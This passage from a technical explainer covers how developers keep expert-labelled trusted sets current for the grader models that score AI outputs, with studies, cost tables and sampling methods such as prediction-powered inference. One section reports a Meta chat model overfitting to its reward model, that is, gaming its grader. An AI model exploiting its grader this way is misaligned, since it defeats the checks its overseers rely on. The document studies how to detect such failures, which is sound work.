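| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
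| Mistral-24B, both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers than on weak models', by 0.9 to 6.2 points. That training can't be the only reason, because the base models scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the strong models' answers before any training. Comparing judges on the same pairs removes this difference in difficulty. On pairs from strong models, retraining on strong models' answers raised scores in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

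On weak models' answers, the retrained judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the judges they would replace. The team also trained two of the base models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. The pattern was the same, but the effects were smaller. Judges trained on weak answers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong ones, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points.

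Singh and colleagues also tried continual training, in which a judge already trained on weak answers gets one more pass over strong ones. They tested this only with DPO on the math problems. It narrowed the gap between the judges' scores on weak and strong answers from 1.5–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points, which is why the researchers call it more balanced. But on strong answers, these judges still scored about four points below those trained only on strong ones, and Ministral-8B had not improved. One extra pass may have been too few, since the other judges trained for three.

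The study refreshed training data, but its results also show how a stale trusted set can mislead a developer. Suppose the developer uses an old set of weak models' answers to choose between the original judge and the retrained one. In six of the nine cases, the original judge scores higher on that set, so the developer keeps it, even though the retrained judge is better on strong answers every time. With DPO, for example, the original Mistral-24B judge leads by 2.3 points on weak answers and trails by 4.4 on strong ones. Some of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance. A developer who refreshes the grader therefore needs to refresh the trusted set too, or the new grader may appear worse even though it has improved on strong answers.

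The questions in the trusted set also need to stay out of the grader's training data. Judges did better on questions they had trained on, even when the answers were new. Mistral-24B, trained with both methods on strong answers, scored 81.3 on questions from its training data and 71.1 on other questions. If a developer refreshes a set by sampling new outputs for questions the grader has trained on, the grader's score may be several points too high.

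These figures don't give false-positive rates, because the judges only chose between two answers. Each pair also needed a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so the test left out problems that a model always solved or always failed.

### A set built from frontier models' solutions

*Hard2Verify* shows how much work it takes to label difficult outputs from strong models. It uses solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from ten mathematical olympiads. The mistakes are the models' own rather than planted. Removing badly formatted solutions left 200, with 1,860 steps in total.

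Fifty-two expert annotators labeled every step, and 35 of them had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through one round of labeling and three of review. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, which together came to about 510 hours for the whole set. The annotators could use language models as aids, so some labels may contain the same mistakes that the graders under test make.

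The reported error rates imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contained a mistake. Those 158 are enough to measure a false-positive rate near 10% to within five percentage points, but only for this mix of problems and models.

Graders scored much lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench, an older set with answers by weaker models. Both sets ask the grader to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the grader's success rates on flawed and correct solutions, so it must do well on both to score high. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model that scores individual steps, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

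The weaker graders erred mainly by accepting nearly every step. When graders judged each step separately, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 90% of the wrong steps and GPT-4.1 accepted 86%, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Under the labeling rules, every step that builds on an earlier mistake is also wrong, so a grader that misses one error can end up accepting several wrong steps.

The stronger models that wrote the solutions are only part of the reason for the lower scores. *Hard2Verify* also has harder problems, and about 79% of its items are open-ended, compared with 10% in ProcessBench. Within *Hard2Verify*, though, all three frontier models caught errors in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions more easily than errors in the stronger models' solutions, which fits Zhou and colleagues' results.

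### When the grading rules change too

New outputs can raise questions that the labeling instructions don't answer. Le, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how LinkedIn revises its rules, its expert labels and its judge model together. The judge grades from 0 to 4 how well a search result fits a query. Product experts have labeled a few hundred examples, called precedents, that show how to apply the written rules. (The paper calls these rules the "Policy", which has nothing to do with a model under training.)

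The team finds problems in the rules and precedents in four ways. Experts report cases where the rules require a grade that seems wrong. Disagreements between experts point to ambiguous rules. When the judge's grade differs from a precedent, experts read the judge's reasoning and correct the label if the judge was right, for example because it found evidence deep in a long profile. And when the judge's reasoning is inconsistent or includes a requirement that isn't in the rules, the team checks whether the rules left a gap.

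The team measured agreement between the judge and the precedents with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes large differences in grade more than small ones. For LinkedIn's people search, the results were:

| Change | Agreement afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.67 |
| Experts corrected labels that the judge had disputed | 0.71 |
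| The team refined the rules for people's names | 0.73 |
| The team clarified how to score industries | 0.75 |
| The team standardized scores for profiles that don't belong to people | 0.77 |

Experts agreed with one another at 0.83, so the judge came fairly close to the practical limit. But the first increase came from changing the labels rather than the judge. Even if all those corrections were right, rechecking only disputed labels favors the judge. The team also revised the rules using the same examples it used to measure agreement, so agreement on new examples is probably somewhat lower than 0.77.

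Changing the rules can also make an unchanged search engine appear better or worse. Le and colleagues report that such shifts looked like regressions and eroded trust in the measurements until the team versioned each set of rules. A small expert set helps because the team can update it within hours of a rule change.

### Regular collection at laboratories

Laboratories collected labels on current outputs before judge models became common. In 2022, Anthropic's paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant described updating its reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. Meta's Llama 2 paper (2023) also reported collecting human comparisons in weekly batches. Before each round of training, Meta collected new comparisons using the latest model, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on unfamiliar outputs.

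*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the general procedure, in which developers train a reward model on people's choices, train the policy against it, and then ask people to compare outputs from the updated policy. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), developers can then use these comparisons to train a reward model on outputs like those the current policy produces.

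These labels are mainly used to train the next grader, but the developer can first run the current grader on the labeled items and record its error rates. After a grader has been trained on those items, its error rates on them would be misleadingly low.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a process of this kind at Meta. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team produced 15 versions of a model for social chat. After releasing a version, the team collected conversations with it, asked trained annotators to rate or compare responses, and used the results to train new reward models and the next version.

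When choosing conversations to label, the team removed near-duplicates, limited any one character to 3% of the data and made sure that at least 10% of the samples were opening exchanges. This gives broader coverage for training than a random sample would, but error rates would need to be weighted to match actual use. The annotators' questions changed as new features and failures appeared, but the two on wrongful refusals and stock phrases stayed the same throughout, so their results are easier to compare over time.

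The team regularly updated its evaluation prompts and kept them separate from the training data. Before launch, it had people compare several versions with both GPT-4o and the previous version. A fixed opponent works like an anchor because results against it remain comparable as the previous version changes.

Some teams use the grader to help choose what experts label next. *OPV* (2025), a paper on a verifier for long mathematical reasoning, updates the verifier after each round of human labels and uses it to select data for the next round. This can give experts the most useful training examples to label, but the selected items aren't a representative sample for measuring error rates.

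### Delays and forgotten mistakes

The policy may have changed again by the time experts finish labeling. In the earlier example of a rare strategy that spreads through training, the grader's false-positive rate was 15% at step 100 and 70% at step 200. A developer who sampled outputs at step 100 and received the labels at step 200 would measure a rate of 15% when the current rate was 70%. Pausing training until the labels arrive prevents this but slows the run. Otherwise, the developer can treat the result as describing only the saved checkpoint and keep watching for a gap between the reward and an independent check.

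Regular updates did not fully protect Meta's chat model. In automated comparisons on users' conversations, the reward model preferred the twelfth version to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of such comparisons. On internal conversations, it preferred the twelfth version only 43.7% of the time. In a test with real users, one measure of engagement hardly changed and the other fell by 2.9%.

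Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two kinds of conversation, as a warning. The 65% limit comes from a few versions of one product, so other developers would need to find their own. The failure suggests that a single round of training can exploit a recently updated grader, which makes it risky to wait for the next scheduled refresh.

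Retiring items is risky because a new grader may miss errors that the previous one caught. Some of Singh and colleagues' retrained judges, for example, lost up to 3.3 points on weak models' answers. A developer who had discarded all such answers wouldn't notice the loss, which would matter if the grader also scored smaller models or if a later policy made the old mistakes again.

The developer can instead move retired items to a separate regression set and run it whenever the grader changes. Experts have already labeled these items, so reusing them only requires running the grader. The developer should exclude the results from the ranking score, because they would hide differences between good graders, and from the current error rates, because they would reflect mistakes the policy no longer makes.

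## What expert labels cost and how to need fewer

The yearly cost of keeping a trusted set current is the product of four numbers:

cost per year = labels per refresh × hours per label × hourly pay × refreshes per year.

Suppose a policy is right 90% of the time and its grader's false-positive rate is near 10%. Measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points takes 1,383 randomly chosen labels. If each label takes an expert half an hour at $100 an hour, refreshing the label set once costs about $69,000, and doing so four times a year costs about $277,000.

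The first two numbers rise as models improve. The number of labels needed doubles each time the share of wrong outputs halves, and longer outputs take longer to check. The table gives the cost of one refresh at $100 an hour. The time per label in the last column is close to what experts spent on each solution in Hard2Verify.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | 10 minutes per label | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours |
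|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,600 | $13,900 | $69,300 |
| 10% | $23,100 | $69,200 | $345,800 |
| 2% | $115,300 | $345,800 | $1,728,800 |

The third number, pay, tends to rise when few people are qualified, and those people may not have time however much they are paid. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), a study of contradictions between peer reviews, limited its annotators to six hours a day to prevent fatigue. At half an hour per label, an expert working those hours could produce 12 labels a day, so ten experts would need about 12 working days to produce 1,383 labels. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, warns that adding newer models will become infeasible without repeating the whole study, because the organization loses access to the experts who graded the earlier models.

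A developer can save money by refreshing the labeled set only when there is reason to. A check using about 200 expert labels can reveal a large rise in the grader's false-positive rate if a tenth of the outputs are wrong. Each check costs $10,000, so monthly checks cost $120,000 a year, compared with $830,000 for a full monthly refresh.

### Documented times and prices

Published labeling times range from about a minute to more than an hour, depending mostly on how much the labeler has to read and verify. In the quickest tasks, the labeler answers one narrow question. For *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for legal chatbots, two experts with master's degrees in law decided whether each of 800 requests for advice was complete. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, research assistants read hospital notes to find out where patients had been living.

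Judging a model's work takes longer. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports how long physicians took to rate summaries of patient records on nine criteria. *ORCA* (2026) gives times for verifying data science code translated from one programming language to another. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared documents, spreadsheets and other work products from their own occupations.

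| Source | What people judged | Time per item | Hourly pay | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LexPilot* | Request for legal advice | 1.1 minutes | $15 | $0.28 |
| *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* | Hospital admission note | 2.5 minutes | $15–20 | $0.63–0.83 |
| Croxford and colleagues | Summary of patient records | 10 minutes | Not reported | – |
| *ORCA* | Short code translation | 15 minutes | $24 | $6 |
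| *When Reviews Disagree* | Pair of peer reviews | 30–40 minutes | Research assistant's wage | – |
| *ORCA* | Translation of a whole project | 1 hour | $24 | $24 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Comparison of professional work products | Over an hour | Not reported | – |

Pay also depends on the country. Korean legal experts who revised and evaluated questions for *KoBLEX* (2025) earned about $30 an hour, twice the rate for *LexPilot*'s Chinese experts. All the reported rates are well below $100, so that figure may be too high for some fields. It may be too low for experts like the professionals who wrote the GDPval tasks, who had 14 years of experience on average.

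GDPval's public portion has 220 tasks. Each model produced three outputs per task, and three experts graded each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work for one person.

The largest documented effort on mathematical proofs is *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), by Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues. Thirteen judges, all former competitors at or near International Mathematical Olympiad level, graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If judges erred independently, each was wrong about 5% of the time.

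Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. To find such errors, someone has to recheck every proof marked right, and when the policy is good, that is almost every proof in the set. Labeling every item twice doubles the cost of a refresh.

### Labeling more of the doubtful outputs

In the previous section's refresh example, experts labeled every output on which two graders disagreed but only a tenth of the others, and weights corrected for the unequal sampling rates. This method, called *stratified sampling*, can reduce the number of labels a refresh needs if the developer divides the labels well among the groups.

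If the policy that is right 90% of the time produces 10,000 outputs, the grader accepts 8,550 of the 9,000 right ones and 100 of the 1,000 wrong ones. A second grader then checks the 8,650 accepted outputs and rejects 650 of them, including 70 of the 100 wrong ones.

*Neyman allocation* is the standard rule for dividing labels among groups. The number of labels for a group is proportional to N × S, where N is the group's size and S is the standard deviation, within the group, of one output's effect on the estimate. The developer has to guess S, for example from the previous refresh. With good guesses, the rule gives this division:

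| Group | Outputs | Wrong outputs | Labels | Wrong outputs that experts find | Outputs each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grader rejects | 1,350 | 900 | 67 | 45 | 20.1 |
| First grader accepts, second rejects | 650 | 70 | 191 | 21 | 3.4 |
| Both accept | 8,000 | 30 | 463 | 2 | 17.3 |

After weighting, the labels give an estimate of about 1,013 wrong outputs. The first grader accepts 106 of these, so its estimated false-positive rate is 10.5%. The 721 labels give about the same margin of error as 1,383 labels on randomly chosen outputs, but cost $36,000 instead of $69,000. Running the second grader adds about $430, at five cents per output.

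The last row, which holds the mistakes both graders share, is the weak point because two items there represent 35 wrong outputs. The saving also shrinks as the graders share more mistakes. If the second grader rejected only 30 of the 100 wrong outputs, the developer would need about 1,130 labels.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the benefit of stratified sampling on three datasets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. They estimated the average human rating rather than a grader's error rate. In their main experiments, they sorted outputs into ten groups by a judge model's score and collected human labels for a quarter of the outputs. When they allocated labels in proportion to group size, stratification helped every time. On the preference data, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher when they sampled without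 the groups.

Giving some groups extra labels was riskier. When the judge's stated uncertainty determined how the labels were divided, the error fell for 13 of the 19 systems and rose for six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge gave the top group scores close to 1, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to five, even though people had approved only 77% of its answers. A policy that makes convincing mistakes causes the same problem, because its wrong outputs end up among those the grader scores highest.

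Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling. They also tried using a pilot round of labels to learn the best division. This worked better than using the judge's uncertainty for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight tests on preference data. The resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

Labeling the same number of answers from every group can give a less accurate estimate than sampling without groups. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark from 200 labels, with answers grouped by the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 2.5 percentage points when labels were divided in proportion to group size and 4.6 when they were divided equally. A simple random sample would have given an error of about 2.8 points.

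Taking equal numbers of items from each model can also test a judge on strong and weak models alike. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) checked its judge on 15 items from each of nine models for each type of score, spread across the judge's score levels. Experts saw neither the model's name nor the judge's verdict. According to the paper, the results don't measure the judge's average agreement with experts over the benchmark's actual output.

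### Prediction-powered inference

A judge's scores can also correct an estimate after experts have labeled a random sample. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts with the judge's average score on many unlabeled outputs and adds the average difference between expert and judge on the labeled ones:

estimate = mean(judge, N unlabeled outputs) + mean(expert − judge, n labeled outputs).

Suppose a judge accepts 90.5% of 10,000 unlabeled outputs. On a separate 300 labeled outputs, it accepts 91%, while experts accept 90% of the same outputs. Subtracting that 1-point difference from 90.5% gives an estimate that 89.5% of outputs are correct.

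*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts PPI with Lee and colleagues' correction, which models the judge's error rates. PPI needs no assumption about those rates because it measures the judge's average bias on the labeled sample. But the labeled outputs must come from the policy under evaluation, so an old trusted set can't be reused.

The variance of the estimate is

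Var(judge)/N + Var(expert − judge)/n.

With enough unlabeled outputs, the first term almost disappears. The second is small only if the judge usually agrees with the experts. A refined version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, which is lower for worse judges. With the best weight, PPI is never less precise than the expert labels alone. At most, it multiplies the effective number of labels by

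1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. For accept-or-reject verdicts,

ρ² = R(1 − R) · J² / [A(1 − A)],

where R is the share of right outputs, A is the share the judge accepts, and J is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate.

The savings shrink as a grader's false-positive rate rises, which is also when the developer most needs to check it. Suppose a policy is right 90% of the time and a grader accepts 95% of right outputs. With a false-positive rate of 10%, ρ² is 0.56, and 300 labels are worth about 680. With a rate of 50%, ρ² falls to 0.21, and the same 300 labels are worth only about 380.

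These figures apply to the policy's pass rate. To estimate a grader's false-positive rate, the developer can use PPI to estimate the share of outputs that are wrong and the share that are both wrong and accepted, then divide the second by the first. This requires a second grader, because the first grader's verdicts give little information about which of its accepted outputs are wrong.

Stratification and PPI use much of the same information, so using both saves fewer labels than the sum of their separate savings. In Liu and colleagues' experiments without score groups, a fitted PPI correction reduced the mean squared error on preference data by 5% to 38%. With ten groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced it by only another 1% to 3.5%.

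### Choosing outputs to label one at a time

*Active selection* decides separately for each output whether to pay for an expert label. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, combine it with PPI. An output that experts don't label contributes the judge's score G to the average. An output that experts label with probability π contributes

G + (H − G)/π,

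where H is the expert's label.

Suppose the judge gives a wrong output a score of 0.9, and the developer sends such outputs to an expert 20% of the time. An unlabeled output contributes 0.9 to the estimate, and a labeled one contributes 0.9 + (0 − 0.9)/0.2, or −3.6. The average over many such outputs is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−3.6) = 0, which matches the expert's score. Any labeling probability above zero gives the right average, but a low probability makes the estimate noisy where the judge is often wrong. So if the developer relies on outdated assumptions about where the judge errs, the estimate loses precision but stays unbiased.

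The method also weighs the costs of the two raters. If π is the same for every output, the best rate is

π = √[(c_judge/c_expert) · D/(V − D)],

where c is the cost of one label, D is the mean squared difference between judge and expert, and V is the variance of the expert's labels. When D is nearly as large as V or larger, the best choice is to ignore the judge and label everything.

For the grader with a false-positive rate of 10%, D is 0.055 and V is 0.09. If a judge's verdict costs five cents and an expert's costs $50, the developer should have experts label 4% of the outputs, which saves about 36% of the cost of using experts alone. At a false-positive rate of 50%, D is 0.095, so the formula says to drop the grader. (The weighted version of PPI would still get a small benefit from it.)

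The saving also depends on the price ratio. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, a trusted label cost about 16 times as much as a judge's score, because a stronger model wrote the label. At that ratio, the best rate for the first grader is 31%, and the saving falls to 12%.

If π can vary, the developer should make it proportional to the judge's expected error on each output, up to a limit of 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 chatbot comparisons. Varying π this way achieved a typical error of five percentage points at about 40% of the cost of using only expensive labels. On a subset limited to the easiest and hardest comparisons, the cost was about 50%.

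The expensive labels in those tests came from Gemini 1.5 Flash rather than from people, and the cheap rater was a small model trained to predict them, which is easier than predicting human experts' labels. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, the gains were smaller, and varying π helped little compared with a fixed rate. The developer also needs some labels at the start to learn where the judge errs. In one version, the researchers labeled all of the first 200 outputs.

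Liu and colleagues tested another active method, RobustASI, on similar data. It beat random selection for 18 of the 19 systems but beat proportional stratified sampling for only four. A developer who already stratifies outputs by score may therefore gain little from RobustASI.

### The limit on what a judge can save

A judge's verdicts could replace nearly all expert labels only if the judge were much more reliable than the model it evaluates. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that if the judge is no more accurate than that model, its verdicts can at most double the effective number of expert labels, however many outputs it scores.

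The theorem has specific conditions. The expert's label and the judge's verdict are both yes or no. The developer takes a random sample for the experts and wants an unbiased estimate of the model's average score. The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right:

0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ model's score.

Under these conditions, ρ² can't exceed one half, so 1/(1 − ρ²) can't exceed 2. Dorner and colleagues also show that, in this setting, no other unbiased method can beat PPI with the best weight.

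An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model and its judge are each right on 90 of 100 outputs. In the best case, the judge rejects all ten wrong outputs and also ten right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, ρ² is 0.44, and each expert label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. In the worst case, the judge accepts everything. It still agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but it saves no labels because its verdicts provide no information. If a share e of the outputs is wrong and the judge is wrong equally often, the best case is ρ² = (1 − 2e)/(2 − 2e), which approaches one half as the model improves and e approaches zero.

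A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model can reduce the number of expert labels needed even further. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit becomes 2/ε, so a judge with a quarter of the model's mistakes could in principle cut the labels needed to one-eighth. A judge can make fewer mistakes than the model when checking is much easier than solving, or when it has a reference answer. Dorner and colleagues also consider judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts. For these judges, the limit of 2 still holds for PPI if their calibrated probabilities match the labels no better, on average, than the model's score.

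In their experiments, the possible gain from yes-or-no verdicts was usually below 2, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model. The exception was when strong judges evaluated the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little more, and the gain slightly exceeded 2 when Llama-3.1-405B judged Llama-3-70B.

Grading mathematical proofs shows how a judge can cross the limit as the policy improves, even if the judge gets no worse. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5 judged 89.3% of the test proofs correctly, while only 36% of the proofs were right. If its two error rates were equal, each expert label combined with its grades would be worth about 2.5 labels used without the judge. With the same error rates on a policy that is right 90% of the time, slightly more often than the judge, each label would be worth about 1.6.

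Later results are consistent with the theorem. Angelopoulos and colleagues' 60% saving is equivalent to a factor of 2.5, but they didn't sample at random, and their judge had learned to imitate the expensive rater. Dorner and colleagues had already named better sampling as a possible way around their limit. But when they combined PPI with stratification, the combination rarely more than doubled the value of labels compared with stratification alone.

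*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* found even smaller savings in October 2026. It had eight models judge one another's answers and used the judges' error rates to correct the results. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, only 6 of 56 pairings needed fewer human labels than a simple random sample, and the best reduced the number by about 31%. No pairing reduced the number of labels needed on MMMU-Pro, a multimodal benchmark.

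Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as having humans label a random sample without a judge. This is partly because the method uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. PPI with the best weight would have done at least as well as the random sample. But the comparison favors the judges, because it leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure their false-positive rates.

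### Labels written by models

Developers can have a model write the labels for far less than experts charge. In Croxford and colleagues' study, o3-mini rated a medical summary in 22 seconds for five cents, while a physician took ten minutes. GPT-5's judgments of the 292 test proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus* cost $118, or about 40 cents each. For simpler sentiment labels, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates $0.0025 per example for a self-hosted model and $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Crowdworkers cost £0.41 per example, so the most expensive models save little on these labels.

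Some of these labels agree well with people's. Agreement between o3-mini and the physicians was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. But the summaries came from GPT-4o and two smaller models, so the figure may not hold for newer models. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three cheap models a reference proof and a grading rubric. Two of them agreed with human graders about as well as frontier models did, at between a quarter and a hundredth of the cost. But human graders failed 14.5% of the proofs that all three approved.

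Such errors are especially harmful in a trusted set. If the model writing the labels misses the same mistakes as the grader, the set labels those outputs as right and counts the grader's acceptance of them as correct. Suppose a policy produces 100 wrong outputs, and the grader and the labeling model each accept 50 of them. If their errors are as correlated as those of the three frontier judges described earlier, 39 of the outputs they accept are the same. The labeling model marks only 50 outputs as wrong, and the grader accepts 11 of those, so its false-positive rate appears to be 22% when it is really 50%. If the same model did both jobs and its verdicts didn't vary, the rate would appear to be zero.

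*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own test of graders for code quality. Human experts scored 15 of its 54 items, and a model calibrated on those scores labeled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement is with a model's labels.

Using the policy itself to write the labels may be worse. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge proofs written by all four, and three of the models were least accurate on their own proofs. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system that writes and checks proofs of open problems, has a critic that shares the author's reading of the problem. If that reading is wrong, the critic is unlikely to notice, and only an expert who knows the intended meaning can catch the error.

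Models can save experts' time without deciding the label. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a model wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and experts then scored the proofs. The experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, physicians spent about 46 minutes per case extracting data from breast cancer records by hand, but about three minutes when they checked a model's extraction instead.

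Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges a summary of each proof's possible flaws, written by o4-mini with instructions not to give a verdict. The judges said they worked faster and found errors more accurately. Their agreement with o4-mini's verdicts didn't change significantly, so there was no sign that the summaries had swayed them. The team still withheld the summaries in experiments where o4-mini was choosing the proofs. A developer can take similar precautions by getting summaries from a model unrelated to the grader and by having experts label some outputs without them, to see whether the error rates differ.
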